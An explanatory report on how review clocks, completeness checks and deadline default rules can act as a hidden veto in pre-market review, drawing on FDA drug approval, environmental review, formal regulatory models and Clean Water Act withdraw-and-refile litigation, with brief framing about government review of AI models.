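# How documents, clocks and deadlines act as a hidden veto in AI deployment review

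## How a pre-market review works and where it can stall

In a pre-market review, a public authority examines a product before its maker may sell it. New drugs go through one in most countries, as do aircraft and many pesticides, and pipelines go through a similar review before anyone may build them. The system is called approval regulation when a firm may not sell a product until a regulator has seen the required tests and given permission. The regulator can keep a product off the market by refusing permission. It can also do so without finding anything wrong with the product, by declaring the file incomplete, stopping or restarting the review clock, or letting time run until the applicant gives up.

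Procedural friction is the time, money and effort that a review's procedure requires, apart from its judgment on the product. Every review has some, and much of it is useful, since a reviewer with half the data can't judge a product properly. A hidden veto occurs when procedure has the same effect as a refusal, without a reasoned refusal on the merits.

The same questions arise for AI because governments have begun to examine models before release, and in 2026 the US government held some back. Like a drug company, a developer waiting for an answer may lose months of sales without ever receiving a refusal it could contest.

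### A drug application from start to finish

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale, runs the review whose steps are easiest to follow. Its modern timetable dates from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Under that Act, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review, and in exchange FDA rules within a set period, originally 12 months for a standard review and six for a priority one. Congress cut the standard period to ten months in 1997. Priority goes to drugs that treat a condition with no satisfactory therapy or that improve significantly on what is already on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* explains that each renewal combines a statute that lets FDA collect the fees with performance goals that FDA negotiates with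 the industry. The current goals are in FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*.

A company can meet with FDA about two months before it applies to agree on what a complete application will contain. Once the company submits, FDA has 60 days for a completeness check, in which it decides whether the application contains enough for a full review to begin. *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, published in eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, lists the grounds on which FDA can turn away an application at this stage. They range from a missing form or an untranslated page to the absence of information that the statute requires.

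If FDA refuses to file the application, the review clock doesn't start. The company may ask within 30 days for an informal conference and afterwards insist that FDA file the application "over protest". Under the goals letter, a company that insists loses its scheduled meetings with the reviewers, who will generally not read amendments or send questions. If the application then fails, no time goal covers the next attempt. Even a company that thinks FDA is wrong about completeness may well do better to fix the application than to protest.

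For a drug with a new active ingredient, the clock starts when the 60 days end. FDA aims to act on 90 percent of standard applications within ten months of that date and 90 percent of priority ones within six, or 12 and eight months after submission. The regulations set a period of 180 days but allow FDA and the applicant to agree on a different one. By day 74, FDA writes to the company about problems it has noticed so far, and the two are in contact again midway through the review and near its end. If the company submits a major amendment, such as a new clinical safety study, FDA may extend the goal date by three months, but only once per review cycle (the period from a submission to a decision).

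The cycle ends with either an approval letter or a complete response letter, which declines to approve the drug in its present form and describes the deficiencies. FDA used to send either an "approvable" or a "not approvable" letter when it did not approve a drug. FDA (2004) proposed replacing both with the complete response letter, and the change took effect in 2008. A company that needs to correct a label now gets the same kind of letter as one that needs to run another trial. Approving or declining the drug meets the time goal, because the goals letter defines "review and act on" as issuing a complete action letter, whether or not it approves anything. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, note that a rejection before the deadline often just returns work to the company and carries much less risk to FDA's reputation than an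 approval.

The company can now resubmit, withdraw or ask for a hearing. A resubmission starts a new review cycle, which lasts two months if the company sends only small items such as revised labelling, and six months otherwise. If the company does nothing for a year, FDA may treat this as a request to withdraw, after warning the company in writing and giving it 30 days to reply. FDA formally refuses an application only if the company has asked for a hearing and the grounds for refusing still stand, so an application can end without a formal refusal.

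Disputes go up the management chain, and FDA aims to answer 90 percent of appeals within 30 days at each level. If the official needs more data or outside advice, FDA can meet that goal by responding with a plan for getting it, and a new 30-day period begins when the information arrives.

### What a question does to the clock

Suppose a regulator has 90 days to decide. The reviewer asks a question on day 80, and the applicant answers on day 125. What happens next depends on how the rules treat the clock while a question is pending, which few outsiders would think to ask about.

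Under a pause, which lawyers call tolling, the clock stops on day 80 with ten days left and resumes on day 125, so the decision is due on day 135. If the answer resets the clock instead, the full period starts again and the decision is due on day 215.

| Rule | Decision due | Days with the reviewer | Days with the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question asked | Day 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Pause | Day 135 | 90 | 45 |
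| Reset | Day 215 | 170 | 45 |

The applicant took 45 days to answer in both cases, so the 80-day gap between the two due dates is exactly the time the reviewer had used before asking. In general, if the review period is L days, the reviewer asks on day q and the applicant answers on day a, the decision is due on day a + L − q with a pause and on day a + L with a reset. A reset therefore always adds q days. That is only 5 days if the question comes on day 5, but a reset after a question on day 80 nearly doubles the reviewer's time.

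An agency that decides on day 215 will report that it met its 90-day deadline, because it counts only the cycle that ended in a decision, which took 90 days. The total time from first submission to final decision was 2.4 times as long. If the reviewer asks another question on day 80 of the second cycle and the applicant again takes 45 days to answer, the due date moves to day 340, and the agency still has not missed a deadline. Drug review can produce the same pattern. If a standard new drug application receives a complete response letter after 12 months, the company needs eight months to fix the application, and FDA then takes six months to review the resubmission, the total is 26 months and FDA has met both of its goals.

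None of this requires bad faith, since a reviewer who reaches the difficult chapter late will ask about it late. But resetting the clock rewards late questions, because the office that is furthest behind gains the most time from one more question. Pausing the clock has its own weakness, because an applicant can file a thin application early to get a place in the queue, then fill the gaps while the clock is stopped. Both are forms of strategic incompleteness, which means filing too little, or calling an adequate file incomplete, in order to affect the clock or the queue. Resets penalize applicants who do this but let reviewers do it with little consequence.

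### Telling a veto from a refusal or a slow review

A company that has waited two years will be inclined to call the wait a veto, and sometimes it's right. A wait amounts to a veto only when it leaves the applicant in practice where a refusal would have, and nobody has given the applicant a reason about the product that it could answer or challenge in court.

A justified refusal meets the first condition but not the second. A complete response letter explaining that the trial was too small may put a company out of business, but the company knows why it was refused and can dispute the decision. A slow but fair review fails the first condition, because the review is progressing and a decision will arrive while it is still worth having. How long that is depends on the product, since a bridge can still be worth building after a two-year wait that would make a piece of software worthless.

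The first condition has some support in case law. According to ELR's *Sierra Club v. Thomas*, a law reporter's digest of an appeals-court ruling about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), when inaction has the same effect as a denial, judges may treat it as a final decision that can be challenged.

Completeness checks make it hard to tell whether an agency is objecting on the merits or only adding friction. An agency that points out a missing safety study is in effect objecting on the merits, because the study is part of the case for the product. A missing signature leaves no such gap. It helps to ask whether the rules required the item in advance and whether its contents could change the decision. If the answer to both is no, the objection only adds friction.

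The test leaves out motive because an overloaded office and a hostile one look much the same from outside. Gavoor and Platt (2025), in *Agency Delay and the Courts*, also set aside the agency's state of mind as difficult to assess. The drawback is that an agency can exercise a hidden veto without anyone there wanting to, merely because Congress gave it too few staff.

The law treats refusal and delay differently. A company can challenge the reasons for a refusal, but its remedies for delay are limited. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US agencies work, requires agencies to conclude matters "within a reasonable time" and lets a court compel a decision, but not dictate what it will be. Judges weigh the length of the delay, the harm it does, the agency's other priorities and any sign of bad faith, and the results are hard to predict. Gavoor and Platt cite a survey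 in which courts had found delays of as little as five months unlawful and as long as ten years lawful. In the 103 published appeals-court opinions from 1992 to 2022 that they collected, the party complaining of delay usually lost. That count probably understates what suing achieves, since it leaves out settlements and cases in which the agency acted once it was in court. Judges also have a decent reason for caution, because ordering an agency to hurry one file can delay others.

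### Four default rules

Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. Much of the penalty lies in the default rule, the legal result if the date passes without a decision. That result can be approval, refusal, loss of authority or nothing. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu 2025) gives examples of each, but they concern agencies that must issue a regulation required by Congress or spend a budget, not agencies that must give a company a decision.

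Under approval by default, an application is approved if the reviewer doesn't act by a deadline. From 1938 to 1962, US drug applications took effect after 60 days unless the government stepped in. Wu's closest example is a 1990 food-labelling law under which FDA's draft rules would become binding if it failed to finish them within 24 months. A reviewer facing such a deadline may find it easiest to refuse the application, or to declare it incomplete so that the clock never starts. If the reviewer does neither, the public gets a product that perhaps nobody has examined.

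Refusing an application by default when the deadline passes strengthens the reviewer, who can block it by waiting. As the date approaches, the applicant has a strong reason to offer concessions or agree to an extension. If the deadline does pass, the applicant at least has a dated refusal to appeal. A 1984 hazardous-waste law applied this kind of default to a whole industry by banning certain disposal methods unless EPA issued rules on them in time.

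Under some rules, a reviewer that misses its deadline loses its authority to decide. Under the Clean Water Act, a state that fails to act within a year on a water-quality certificate for a federally licensed project waives its right to decide. The applicant may still need other permits, but it no longer needs that certificate. Wu points out that this is a poor penalty for an agency that never wanted the task, since missing the deadline excuses it from the work. The penalty is more effective when the agency wants to impose conditions and would lose the chance.

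The last possibility is that nothing happens when the agency misses its deadline. It keeps its power to decide and waits to see whether anyone sues. The Supreme Court recognised deadlines of this sort in *Dolan v. United States* (2010). They do have some effect. Wu cites Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), which found that statutory deadlines speed up rulemaking by about 100 days on average, though agencies still finished an average of 386 days late. An agency's silence keeps a product off the market if the firm needs permission to sell it, but not if the firm only has to give notice.

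FDA's goals are of this last kind. If the ten months run out without a decision, the company still may not sell the drug. FDA is under pressure to meet the deadline because it depends on the fees and faces public criticism. That pressure is strong enough that approvals bunch just before the deadline, and researchers have closely studied the consequences for safety. Carpenter and colleagues observe that once the date has passed, the drug can no longer count towards the year's target, so FDA has less reason to hurry.

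### Environmental review

The second large body of evidence comes from the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must write an environmental impact statement, which details the likely effects and the alternatives. Granting a permit counts as an action, so the Act also covers private pipelines, mines and power lines that need one. For smaller or doubtful cases, the agency writes a shorter environmental assessment, and it can exempt routine categories of action. The Act also applies to drug review, where FDA may refuse to file an application that lacks a required environmental assessment or a justified claim to exemption.

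Unlike a drug application, which the company compiles and FDA judges, an impact statement is the agency's own document, though a contractor often does much of the drafting. Since 2023 the law has also required agencies to let project sponsors prepare drafts under supervision. The agency announces that it will prepare a statement, asks what the study should cover, publishes a draft, takes public comments, and issues a final version before it decides.

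The Act also sets no standard that a project must meet. The Act itself allows an agency to approve a project even after properly documenting that it would cause severe damage. Opponents who sue under it therefore argue that the document is inadequate, and if they win, the usual result is more study. Completeness is the first hurdle in drug review, but here it is the only issue in dispute, and outsiders can raise it after the agency has decided.

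In 2023, Congress added time limits of two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment. The agency may extend these limits after consulting the applicant. If the agency misses a deadline, the project isn't automatically approved, but the sponsor can ask a court to set a new schedule.

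## What formal models say about waiting, paperwork and thin applications

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful product or by keeping a good one off the market. Writers on regulation call these Type I and Type II errors but disagree about which is which. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, use Type I for approving a bad product, while Kaivanto (2025), writing about AI policy, uses it for blocking a good one. The terms "wrongful approval" and "wrongful refusal" avoid this confusion.

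In some of the models, more procedure leads to fewer wrongful approvals and more wrongful refusals, as most people would guess. But in one, more burdensome paperwork has the opposite effect.

### Why a careful reviewer waits

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, treats approval as a stopping problem: how long should a reviewer go on learning about a product before making a decision that is hard to undo? The reviewer in the model knows how well a drug works but not how dangerous it is. Evidence of harm builds up over time as

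X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true danger (the rate at which it harms people) and σz(t) is random noise. The reviewer starts with a rough guess about μ and revises it as evidence comes in. If the variance of that first guess is s, the variance left after t periods is

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

Each period of review reduces the reviewer's uncertainty by less than the one before. If s and σ² are both 4, the first period cuts the variance from 4 to 2, but the tenth only cuts it from 0.40 to 0.36.

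Waiting also delays the payoff A that the reviewer gets from approval, and the reviewer values later payoffs less, discounting them at a rate δ. A is larger when more patients have the disease, when they and their allies press harder, and when they have no other treatment. Under a simple cost-benefit test, the reviewer would approve the drug as soon as its estimated danger fell below δA. Carpenter's reviewer holds out for a lower estimate, because the next batch of evidence may show that the drug is worse than it looks. This extra margin shrinks as the uncertainty does. The reviewer approves when the value of one more period of learning no longer exceeds the loss from delaying the payoff.

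The margin exists because the reviewer can't fully undo an approval. FDA can withdraw a drug, but Carpenter assumes that this does nothing for the agency's reputation, since the public has already seen the harm and concluded that the agency made a mistake. Fear of blame therefore makes it more valuable to find out about harm in advance. It also makes each harm count for more relative to the benefit of approval, which can lengthen the wait considerably. In a simplified version of the model that Carpenter uses in a proof, the expected wait is 1/(δA − μ). With δA at 10 and μ at 4, that is a sixth of a time unit. Doubling the blame for each harm has the same effect as halving δA to 5, which extends the wait to a full unit. If the blame tripled, the reviewer might never approve the drug.

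Harm from delay attracts less blame because it is harder to see. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay by critics of the agency, argues that officials worry less about withholding a good drug because nobody can identify the people it would have helped. The essay allows for exceptions where patients are organised, as they were over AIDS. Carpenter describes such a case, in which protesters came to FDA headquarters during the review of the AIDS drug ddI and the agency approved it quickly. But the model doesn't establish that reviewers wait too long. A reviewer who cared only about patients would also want a margin of safety, because withdrawing a drug can't reverse the deaths it has caused.

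In Carpenter's model, the reviewer cannot reject a drug, but a drug whose true danger is above δA may stay under review forever. Carpenter calls this de facto rejection. It resembles a hidden veto, although the reviewer would have had grounds to refuse these drugs. Carpenter and Ting point out that a good drug always gets approved eventually in this model. The wait can be long, however, and a company may run out of money before it ends.

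Firms that the reviewer already knows have an advantage, even if the reviewer is neutral. Part of a drug's danger depends on who makes it, and the reviewer learns this from the firm's earlier applications. The reviewer therefore starts with less uncertainty and has less to gain from waiting. Up to a point, this helps even a familiar firm with a worse-than-average safety record. Early drugs for a disease also tend to have an advantage, because patients who already have a treatment stop pressing for another. If two drugs each cure half the patients who take them, the second to arrive has only half as many people left to cure.

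The economist George Stigler took advantages for established firms as a sign of regulatory capture, in which regulation consistently serves a regulated industry or firm rather than the public. Carpenter shows that these advantages can arise without capture, so their presence alone doesn't establish whether an industry has captured its regulator. A better test is to account for how often each firm has applied before. If familiarity explains the advantage of large firms, that advantage should then fade.

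Real evidence doesn't always build up smoothly. Carpenter and Grimmer (2007), in *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization*, add sudden bad events to the model, such as a case of liver failure in a trial. Good news still arrives gradually, but a single bad event can set an application back a long way.

In *The Downside of Deadlines*, Carpenter and Grimmer (2009) then give the reviewer a bonus for approving before a set date. The bonus lowers the standard of evidence until the deadline, after which the standard jumps back up. Approvals come sooner on average, and more of them are wrongful. No approvals come just after the deadline. Deadlines can also make approval times less predictable, because cases that miss the date may drag on.

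A legislature could hardly foresee how the size of the bonus would affect reviews. In one simulation with a deadline at 26 time units, raising the bonus from 0.5 to 10 cut the expected review time from 75.8 units to 11.4. In another, the rate of wrongful approvals barely changed at low bonuses, then rose steeply as the bonus went from 11 to 13. A legislature that tried a small bonus and saw no harm might wrongly conclude that a larger one was safe.

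The model assumes that a reviewer earns the bonus only by approving, which fits FDA badly because the agency also meets its goal by sending a complete response letter. The model therefore probably overstates the pressure to approve a doubtful drug, and it leaves out the reviewer who meets the deadline by sending the file back. Researchers have since measured the effects of deadlines at FDA and the patent office.

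### When the applicant chooses what to file

Carpenter's 2004 model takes the flow of applications as given. In practice, firms consider what the reviewer will accept when they decide what to file and when. Carpenter and Ting model this as a game between a regulator and a firm that knows more about its product. The firm can run up to two tests, and both sides see the results. Before each test and after the last one, the firm can file or withdraw. If the regulator approves, the firm's payoff is the product's quality, x, and the regulator's is x − k, so k is the regulator's standard. The firm would gain from selling some products that fall below that standard.

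An example with invented numbers shows how the regulator's standard affects who files. Suppose the standard is a 35 percent success rate. A firm's private knowledge about a strong product is equivalent to two successes in six trials, and about a weak product, one success in six. The regulator sees one public success for each product. That success raises the strong product to three in seven, or 43 percent, which meets the standard. It raises the weak product only to two in seven, or 29 percent, so the weak product needs a second success to pass.

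Now suppose a quarter of all products are strong. The average quality of those that pass their first test is 34.3 percent. If the standard were 34 percent, the regulator would approve them all, and every firm with one success would file at once. With a standard of 35 percent, the regulator can't approve them all, but it can't refuse them all either, because if weak firms stayed away, every file would be worth approving, and the weak firms would then come back.

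The game has an equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side gains by changing) in which the regulator refuses some of these early filings. About four in five of the weak firms with one success file anyway, and the rest test again. In another possible equilibrium, nobody files before a second test, so strong products arrive later than the regulator would like. This second equilibrium can exist only when the regulator starts out with a low opinion of the products it expects to see.

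Firms with the best private information and early results generally file first, while others test more or give up, so a thin application can be a sign of strength. The regulator can deter the worst products but not those just below its standard, and the average quality of the products it approves often exactly equals that standard.

The table continues the illustration and shows the surprising effect of making it more expensive to file. The standard is 35 percent, and the equilibrium is the one where some firms file early. A perfect product is worth 1 to the firm and a test costs 0.005.

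| Filing cost | Early filings refused | Early filings that are weak but approved | Early filings that are strong but refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 27% | 40% | 12% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 47% | 6% |

When filing costs more, firms are less willing to file for products they expect to fail, so the regulator trusts filings more and refuses fewer of them. This leniency attracts weak firms as fast as the higher cost deters them. They make up 55 percent of early filings in both rows, but more of them are approved when the cost is higher. Costlier paperwork has reduced wrongful refusals and increased wrongful approvals, without adding any information about the products. Carpenter and Ting suggest that consumer-safety groups should therefore want high standards and cheap filing, while patient groups should want the opposite.

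The effect of testing costs is different, and depends on how long a firm tests before filing. If tests become more expensive, a weak firm is more tempted to skip the second one and file early. The regulator responds by refusing more early filings, so fewer of them are wrongly approved. After longer testing, a firm's willingness to pay for another test generally makes its filing more credible, so wrongful approvals rise with the cost.

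All this assumes that the regulator sees every test. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, acknowledge that this is not strictly true even for drugs, since a company may hold trial records that the regulator doesn't. They also argue that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the required experiments rather than the agency's decision. If so, much of the expense of drug development pays for evidence and should not be counted as procedural friction.

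### Ordeals and political control

Procedure can also sort applicants without producing any evidence. The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser made this argument about welfare benefits in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). A government that can't easily tell who needs a benefit can attach an ordeal to it, such as a long queue or a tedious form. Suppose the benefit is worth $100 to someone who needs it and $40 to someone who doesn't, and waiting in the queue is as bad for each of them as losing $50. Only the person in need will join the queue. The time spent waiting is wasted, but the waste may be smaller than what the government saves by not paying people who don't need the benefit.

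An ordeal works only if the people it is meant to help find it more worthwhile than others do, which is doubtful in product review. If all firms were equally rich, a long form might deter those with little faith in their products. But a year's delay that an established company can survive may put a start-up with a better product out of business, in which case the delay favors the firm with more money. A required safety study is a better filter because it discourages firms with bad products and also gives the reviewer information about the good ones.

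In articles of 1987 and 1989, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast and the economist Roger Noll studied who writes an agency's procedures and for whose benefit. As Carpenter and colleagues summarise the argument, legislators can't supervise every decision an agency makes, so they write rules in advance that steer it towards the groups they favour. They may impose tight deadlines, make certain decisions hard to issue, or force the agency to rely on private interests for its information. Nobody then has to pressure the agency afterwards. If this is right, years before a particular applicant files, a document requirement may already have settled who tends to win.

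This is hard to prove. Carpenter and colleagues caution that a deadline rarely reveals what Congress meant by it, and Carpenter faults Stigler for reasoning backwards from who gained. A more cautious claim is that agencies respond to what their overseers can see. A missed deadline is obvious and the resulting budget cut would come quickly, while the harm from a bad decision may take years to appear and be hard to trace, so an agency under pressure will tend to protect its record of meeting deadlines.

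Procedural burdens can also change how much an agency learns before it decides. Stephenson (2007), in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, models an agency that faces such a burden when it issues a new regulation. A heavier burden gives the agency more reason to study the matter first if it would regulate even without studying it, but less reason if it would otherwise leave things as they are, because it is then less likely to act on what it finds. If this result carries over to product review, where doing nothing keeps the product off the market, making approval more laborious could leave a sceptical reviewer knowing less about the product.

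### An illustration: when an applicant gives up

In the stopping model, a good product always gets through because the applicant never runs out of patience. A simple formula shows what happens when it does. An applicant continues while

pV·e^(−rD) − kD − F > 0

Here p is the chance of approval, V is the product's value today, r is the yearly rate at which that value decays, and D is the delay in years. The yearly cost of waiting is k (no longer the regulator's standard), and F is the cost of filing. In an invented example, p = 0.6, V = 100, r = 0.1, k = 15 and F = 20. With no delay, the project is worth 60 − 20 = 40. With a two-year delay, the product's expected value is about 49 and the costs are 50, so applying stops being worthwhile at a delay of just under two years. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

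| Case | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 23.5 months |
| Waiting costs 30 a year | 13.5 months |
| Filing costs 40 | 11.6 months |
| Chance of approval is 0.4 | 12.8 months |
| Approval is certain | 40.9 months |
| Value halves every six months | 6.5 months |
| Value halves every six months and approval is certain | 9.8 months |

The last row shows a hidden veto caused by delay alone. The regulator would certainly approve the product, but a ten-month review is enough to make the firm drop it.

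When value decays this quickly, the rules on the review clock can determine whether a firm files. In the earlier example of a 90-day review, a late question led to a decision on day 135 if the clock paused and on day 215 if it reset. With a 0.6 chance of approval and a value that halves every six months, filing is worthwhile only if the decision comes by day 199. A firm that foresaw the question would therefore file under the pause rule but not under the reset rule.

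A firm that had already filed when the question came would be harder to drive out, because it can't recover F or the waiting costs it has already paid. On day 80, it would stay, because the expected value of about 26 on day 215 exceeds the remaining waiting costs of less than 6. On these numbers, friction keeps more products away when firms expect it than when it surprises them. An agency that counted only withdrawn applications would miss the firms that never filed.

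None of these models can show how large the effects are in practice. Nobody can directly observe how much a reviewer fears blame or how low an opinion a firm has of its own product. When Carpenter and Ting tested their model on FDA approvals, they had no direct measure of filing costs, so they used the 1992 user-fee law as a stand-in, reasoning that faster reviews saved companies more than the fees cost them. All four of their estimates linked shorter approval times to fewer wrongful approvals, as the model predicts, but only two were statistically significant. They also couldn't separate the law's effects from those of other changes in the same years, such as better ways of detecting a drug's hazards before approval. The decay rate in the formula needs measuring too, since no model of review can show whether the market value of AI models really halves in six months.

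## The legal record on pausing and resetting review clocks

Models of review rest on assumptions about what reviewers and applicants want. Lawsuits over review clocks sometimes show what they actually want, because the parties' contracts and emails become part of the court record. The fullest record concerns section 401 of the Clean Water Act, which gives a state at most one year to decide whether a federally licensed project will meet water-quality standards. For decades, applicants in several states withdrew their requests shortly before the year ran out and filed them again, on the theory that refiling gave the state a new year to decide.

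### One year to decide

Section 401 applies to any project that needs a federal licence or permit and may discharge into navigable waters. Hydroelectric dams and interstate gas pipelines are typical examples, and both need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The state can certify the project, certify it with conditions, or refuse. A refusal blocks the federal licence, and any conditions the state sets become part of that licence.

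A state loses its say over a federal licence if it "fails or refuses to act" within a reasonable period, which can never exceed a year. Congress wanted to stop states from holding up licences through "sheer inactivity", a phrase from a 1970 congressional report that Judge Edwards (2025) quotes in *Village of Morrisville, Vermont v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. Judge Friedland (2022) points out in *California State Water Resources Control Board v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* that a hydroelectric licence lasts 40 years by default and up to 50, so a state that misses the deadline may have to put up with a substandard dam for decades.

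If a dam's licence expires during the review, FERC issues one-year licences on the same terms, so the dam keeps running. That rule explains much of what applicants did.

### PacifiCorp's annual letter

*Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), concerns dams on the Klamath River in California and Oregon. The power company PacifiCorp ran them under a licence that dated from 1954 and expired in 2006. The dams did not meet modern environmental standards, and upgrading them was presumably not worth the cost, so PacifiCorp proposed to relicense the upper dams and take the lower ones out of service.

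The company asked both states for certification in 2006. In 2010, it signed a settlement with the states, several tribes, farmers, conservation groups and others. The settlement aimed to decommission dams by 2020, put the states' reviews on hold and required PacifiCorp to withdraw and refile its requests "as necessary to avoid the certifications being deemed waived". Each year the company sent a one-page letter that withdrew and resubmitted the same request. The federal money the plan depended on never came, and by 2019 neither state had decided.

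The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not signed the settlement. In 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had lost their authority. FERC declined, reasoning that each letter was a new request with its own one-year deadline. The D.C. Circuit found that the letters were not new requests, called the states' conduct "deliberate and contractual idleness", and held that both states had lost the power to certify. The court left open what would happen if an applicant withdrew a request and filed a truly different one.

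PacifiCorp kept generating power during the delay, so the delay was not a veto on the company, but it hurt the people downstream, who got neither a new licence with modern conditions nor the removal of the dams. Their complaint about the delay took more than six years to resolve, partly because the court put the case on hold after some parties amended the settlement.

### FERC goes further than the court

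As late as January 2018, FERC maintained that refiling restarted the one-year review period "no matter how formulaic or perfunctory" the process was. After *Hoopa Valley*, it reversed its position and went further than the court, finding in a series of orders that states had lost their authority even without a written agreement.

FERC's *Order on Waiver of Water Quality Certification* (2020) gives an example. The Yuba County Water Agency in California requested certification on August 24, 2017. A month before the deadline, a state water board staff member emailed to say the board still lacked an environmental study and asked the agency to "submit a withdraw/resubmit" as soon as possible. The agency proposed August 20. The staff member asked for an earlier date, explaining that management got "a little antsy" in the last three weeks because a denial letter took time to reach the director.

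The agency refiled on August 3 and stated that its project had not changed. The reset gave the board another 344 days. FERC found the emails sufficient to show that the board had coordinated with the applicant to get around the deadline, and it called the state's reason for the delay "immaterial".

The Supreme Court declined to review *Hoopa Valley* in December 2019, according to a timeline by Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme (EELP). That month, FERC confirmed that New York had lost its authority over the Constitution Pipeline, whose developer had refiled twice after the state indicated it needed more time.

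### The appeals courts ask for proof

The Fourth Circuit then rejected FERC's reading of such emails in a North Carolina case in 2021, and the Ninth Circuit did the same in 2022, throwing out the Yuba order and two similar ones. Friedland explains that state law barred the board from certifying a project without an evaluation under the California Environmental Quality Act. The applicants were public bodies and had to prepare most of these evaluations themselves, but in December 2019 the board was still waiting for them to begin. State rules required the board to deny a certification request without an evaluation unless the applicant withdrew it. The court therefore read the emails as reminders to applicants who would rather withdraw than be denied.

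That is a generous reading of an email that asks for a withdrawal "as soon as possible". The court's argument about motive is stronger. The board could impose conditions on these dams only by finishing its review, so delay postponed those conditions and gained the board little. The court also agreed with the Fourth Circuit that a state should not lose such an important power because of "routine informational emails".

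In *Morrisville*, the D.C. Circuit limited *Hoopa Valley* to cases where the state had taken part in a plan to delay. The law firm Troutman, in a note on another D.C. Circuit ruling from July 2025, observes that no court since *Hoopa Valley* had found enough evidence of a coordinated scheme to withdraw and resubmit. But in a 2021 case cited by Edwards, where New York had instead asked an applicant to agree to a different date of receipt, the Second Circuit upheld FERC's finding that the state had lost its power to decide.

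An explicit agreement to move the deadline is therefore risky, while an unwritten custom that both sides understand has generally survived in court. This distinction protects states that are waiting for an applicant's overdue study, but it would also protect a state and a company that wanted the same delay as in the Klamath case and kept their agreement out of their letters.

### Why applicants wanted the reset too

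The Nevada Irrigation District, a Californian water agency, held a 50-year licence from 1963 for its Yuba-Bear project. The licence predated section 401, so it contained no state water-quality conditions under that section. When it expired in 2013, the district kept operating under annual licences with the same terms, and its application for a new long-term licence was still pending in 2022. Each reset of the review clock postponed conditions that would probably have cost the district money.

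Applicants also disliked having a denial on file. At the Ninth Circuit hearing, FERC suggested that a denial could worry investors and endanger the federal licence, since it might look as though the applicant wasn't pursuing certification diligently. The applicants added that after a denial they would have had to appeal or risk losing the right to do so later.

The village of Morrisville, Vermont, applied for certification of its hydroelectric project in January 2014. The state wanted stricter conditions than the village had planned for, so Morrisville withdrew and refiled its application that November and again in September 2015 to gain time to bargain. In internal correspondence, the village weighed how likely it was to face onerous conditions if talks ended too soon. Vermont in effect gave the village more time in exchange for a concession, accepting the second refiling only on condition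 that Morrisville eventually adopt the state's recommendations on water flow.

Vermont issued its certification, with conditions, less than a year later. Morrisville challenged the conditions in state court and lost, then argued that its own refilings had ended Vermont's power to impose any. Edwards rejected this argument because the village had refiled in its own interest. The three Californian applicants had also asked FERC to strip the board of its authority after they had sent the letters themselves.

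The developer of a new pipeline, by contrast, has no old licence to fall back on and earns nothing while it waits. It may still refile when a state asks, but probably to avoid a refusal.

### Denial without prejudice and the states' case for more time

A denial without prejudice refuses a request but leaves the applicant free to file again. California's water board sent one to the Nevada Irrigation District on the day of the *Hoopa Valley* decision and soon sent them to the other two applicants. As EPA (2026) notes in a January proposal to revise the section 401 rules, the D.C. Circuit held in 2022 that such a denial counts as acting on the request, so the state keeps its authority.

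A denial followed by a new filing restarts the review clock, just as a reset does. But a denial gives the applicant a dated decision with reasons, which it can challenge in state court, while a withdrawal leaves no decision to challenge. A denial based on a missing study that the rules required from the start is a reasoned refusal rather than a hidden veto.

States respond to complaints about delay by saying that a year is often too short. California's environmental evaluation can take more than a year for a complex project, and other states ask for fish studies or plans to monitor water quality. If the year ends before this work is done, a state faces what the courts have called a "Hobson's choice" between certifying without the information it needs and giving up its power.

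FERC once started a state's one-year review clock when the state found a request acceptable for processing, but later switched to the day the state received it. In 2018 the Second Circuit also required the clock to start on receipt, because a state that could decide when a file was complete might ask for more information indefinitely. That concern is reasonable, but starting the clock on receipt lets an applicant use up the state's year with an incomplete file. The states' argument is persuasive where an applicant hasn't begun a required study, but it doesn't justify the Klamath delay, because that request had been ready for review for more than a decade.

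In 2020 California's legislature gave the board another way to meet the deadline. If the board risks losing its authority, it may certify a project before the environmental evaluation is finished and reserve the right to revise the certificate afterwards.

### The federal rules of 2024 and 2026

FERC's *Establishing Reasonable Period of Time and Clarifications Regarding Clean Water Act Section* (2024) settled that a state has a full year from receipt of a request in every FERC proceeding that requires a certification. EPA, which writes the general rules under section 401, has changed its position more often. Its 2020 rule barred states from asking for a withdrawal. Its 2023 rule dropped the ban and let states add to the list of documents required in a request.

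On December 2, 2026, EPA (2026) announced a final rule that restores the ban and sets one national checklist for starting the clock. It also limits the state's review to discharges from a specific source, such as a pipe, rather than the whole project. A state may change a certificate only if the applicant agrees, which could prevent California from carrying out its plan to certify early and revise later. The rule takes effect on February 2, 2027, according to ECOticias' *Some states and Tribes opposed it, but the EPA has finalized a* (2026).

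In its January proposal, EPA said it preferred a flat ban because a test of the state's intentions would be hard to apply. Applicants could still withdraw on their own initiative, and states could still deny without prejudice. States could also keep asking for information during the year, but those requests would not stop the clock. If the final rule works the same way, the ban may change the paperwork more than the length of the wait. The Yuba staff member could no longer send that email, but the board could send a denial instead, and an applicant who wanted more time would know to withdraw without a reminder.

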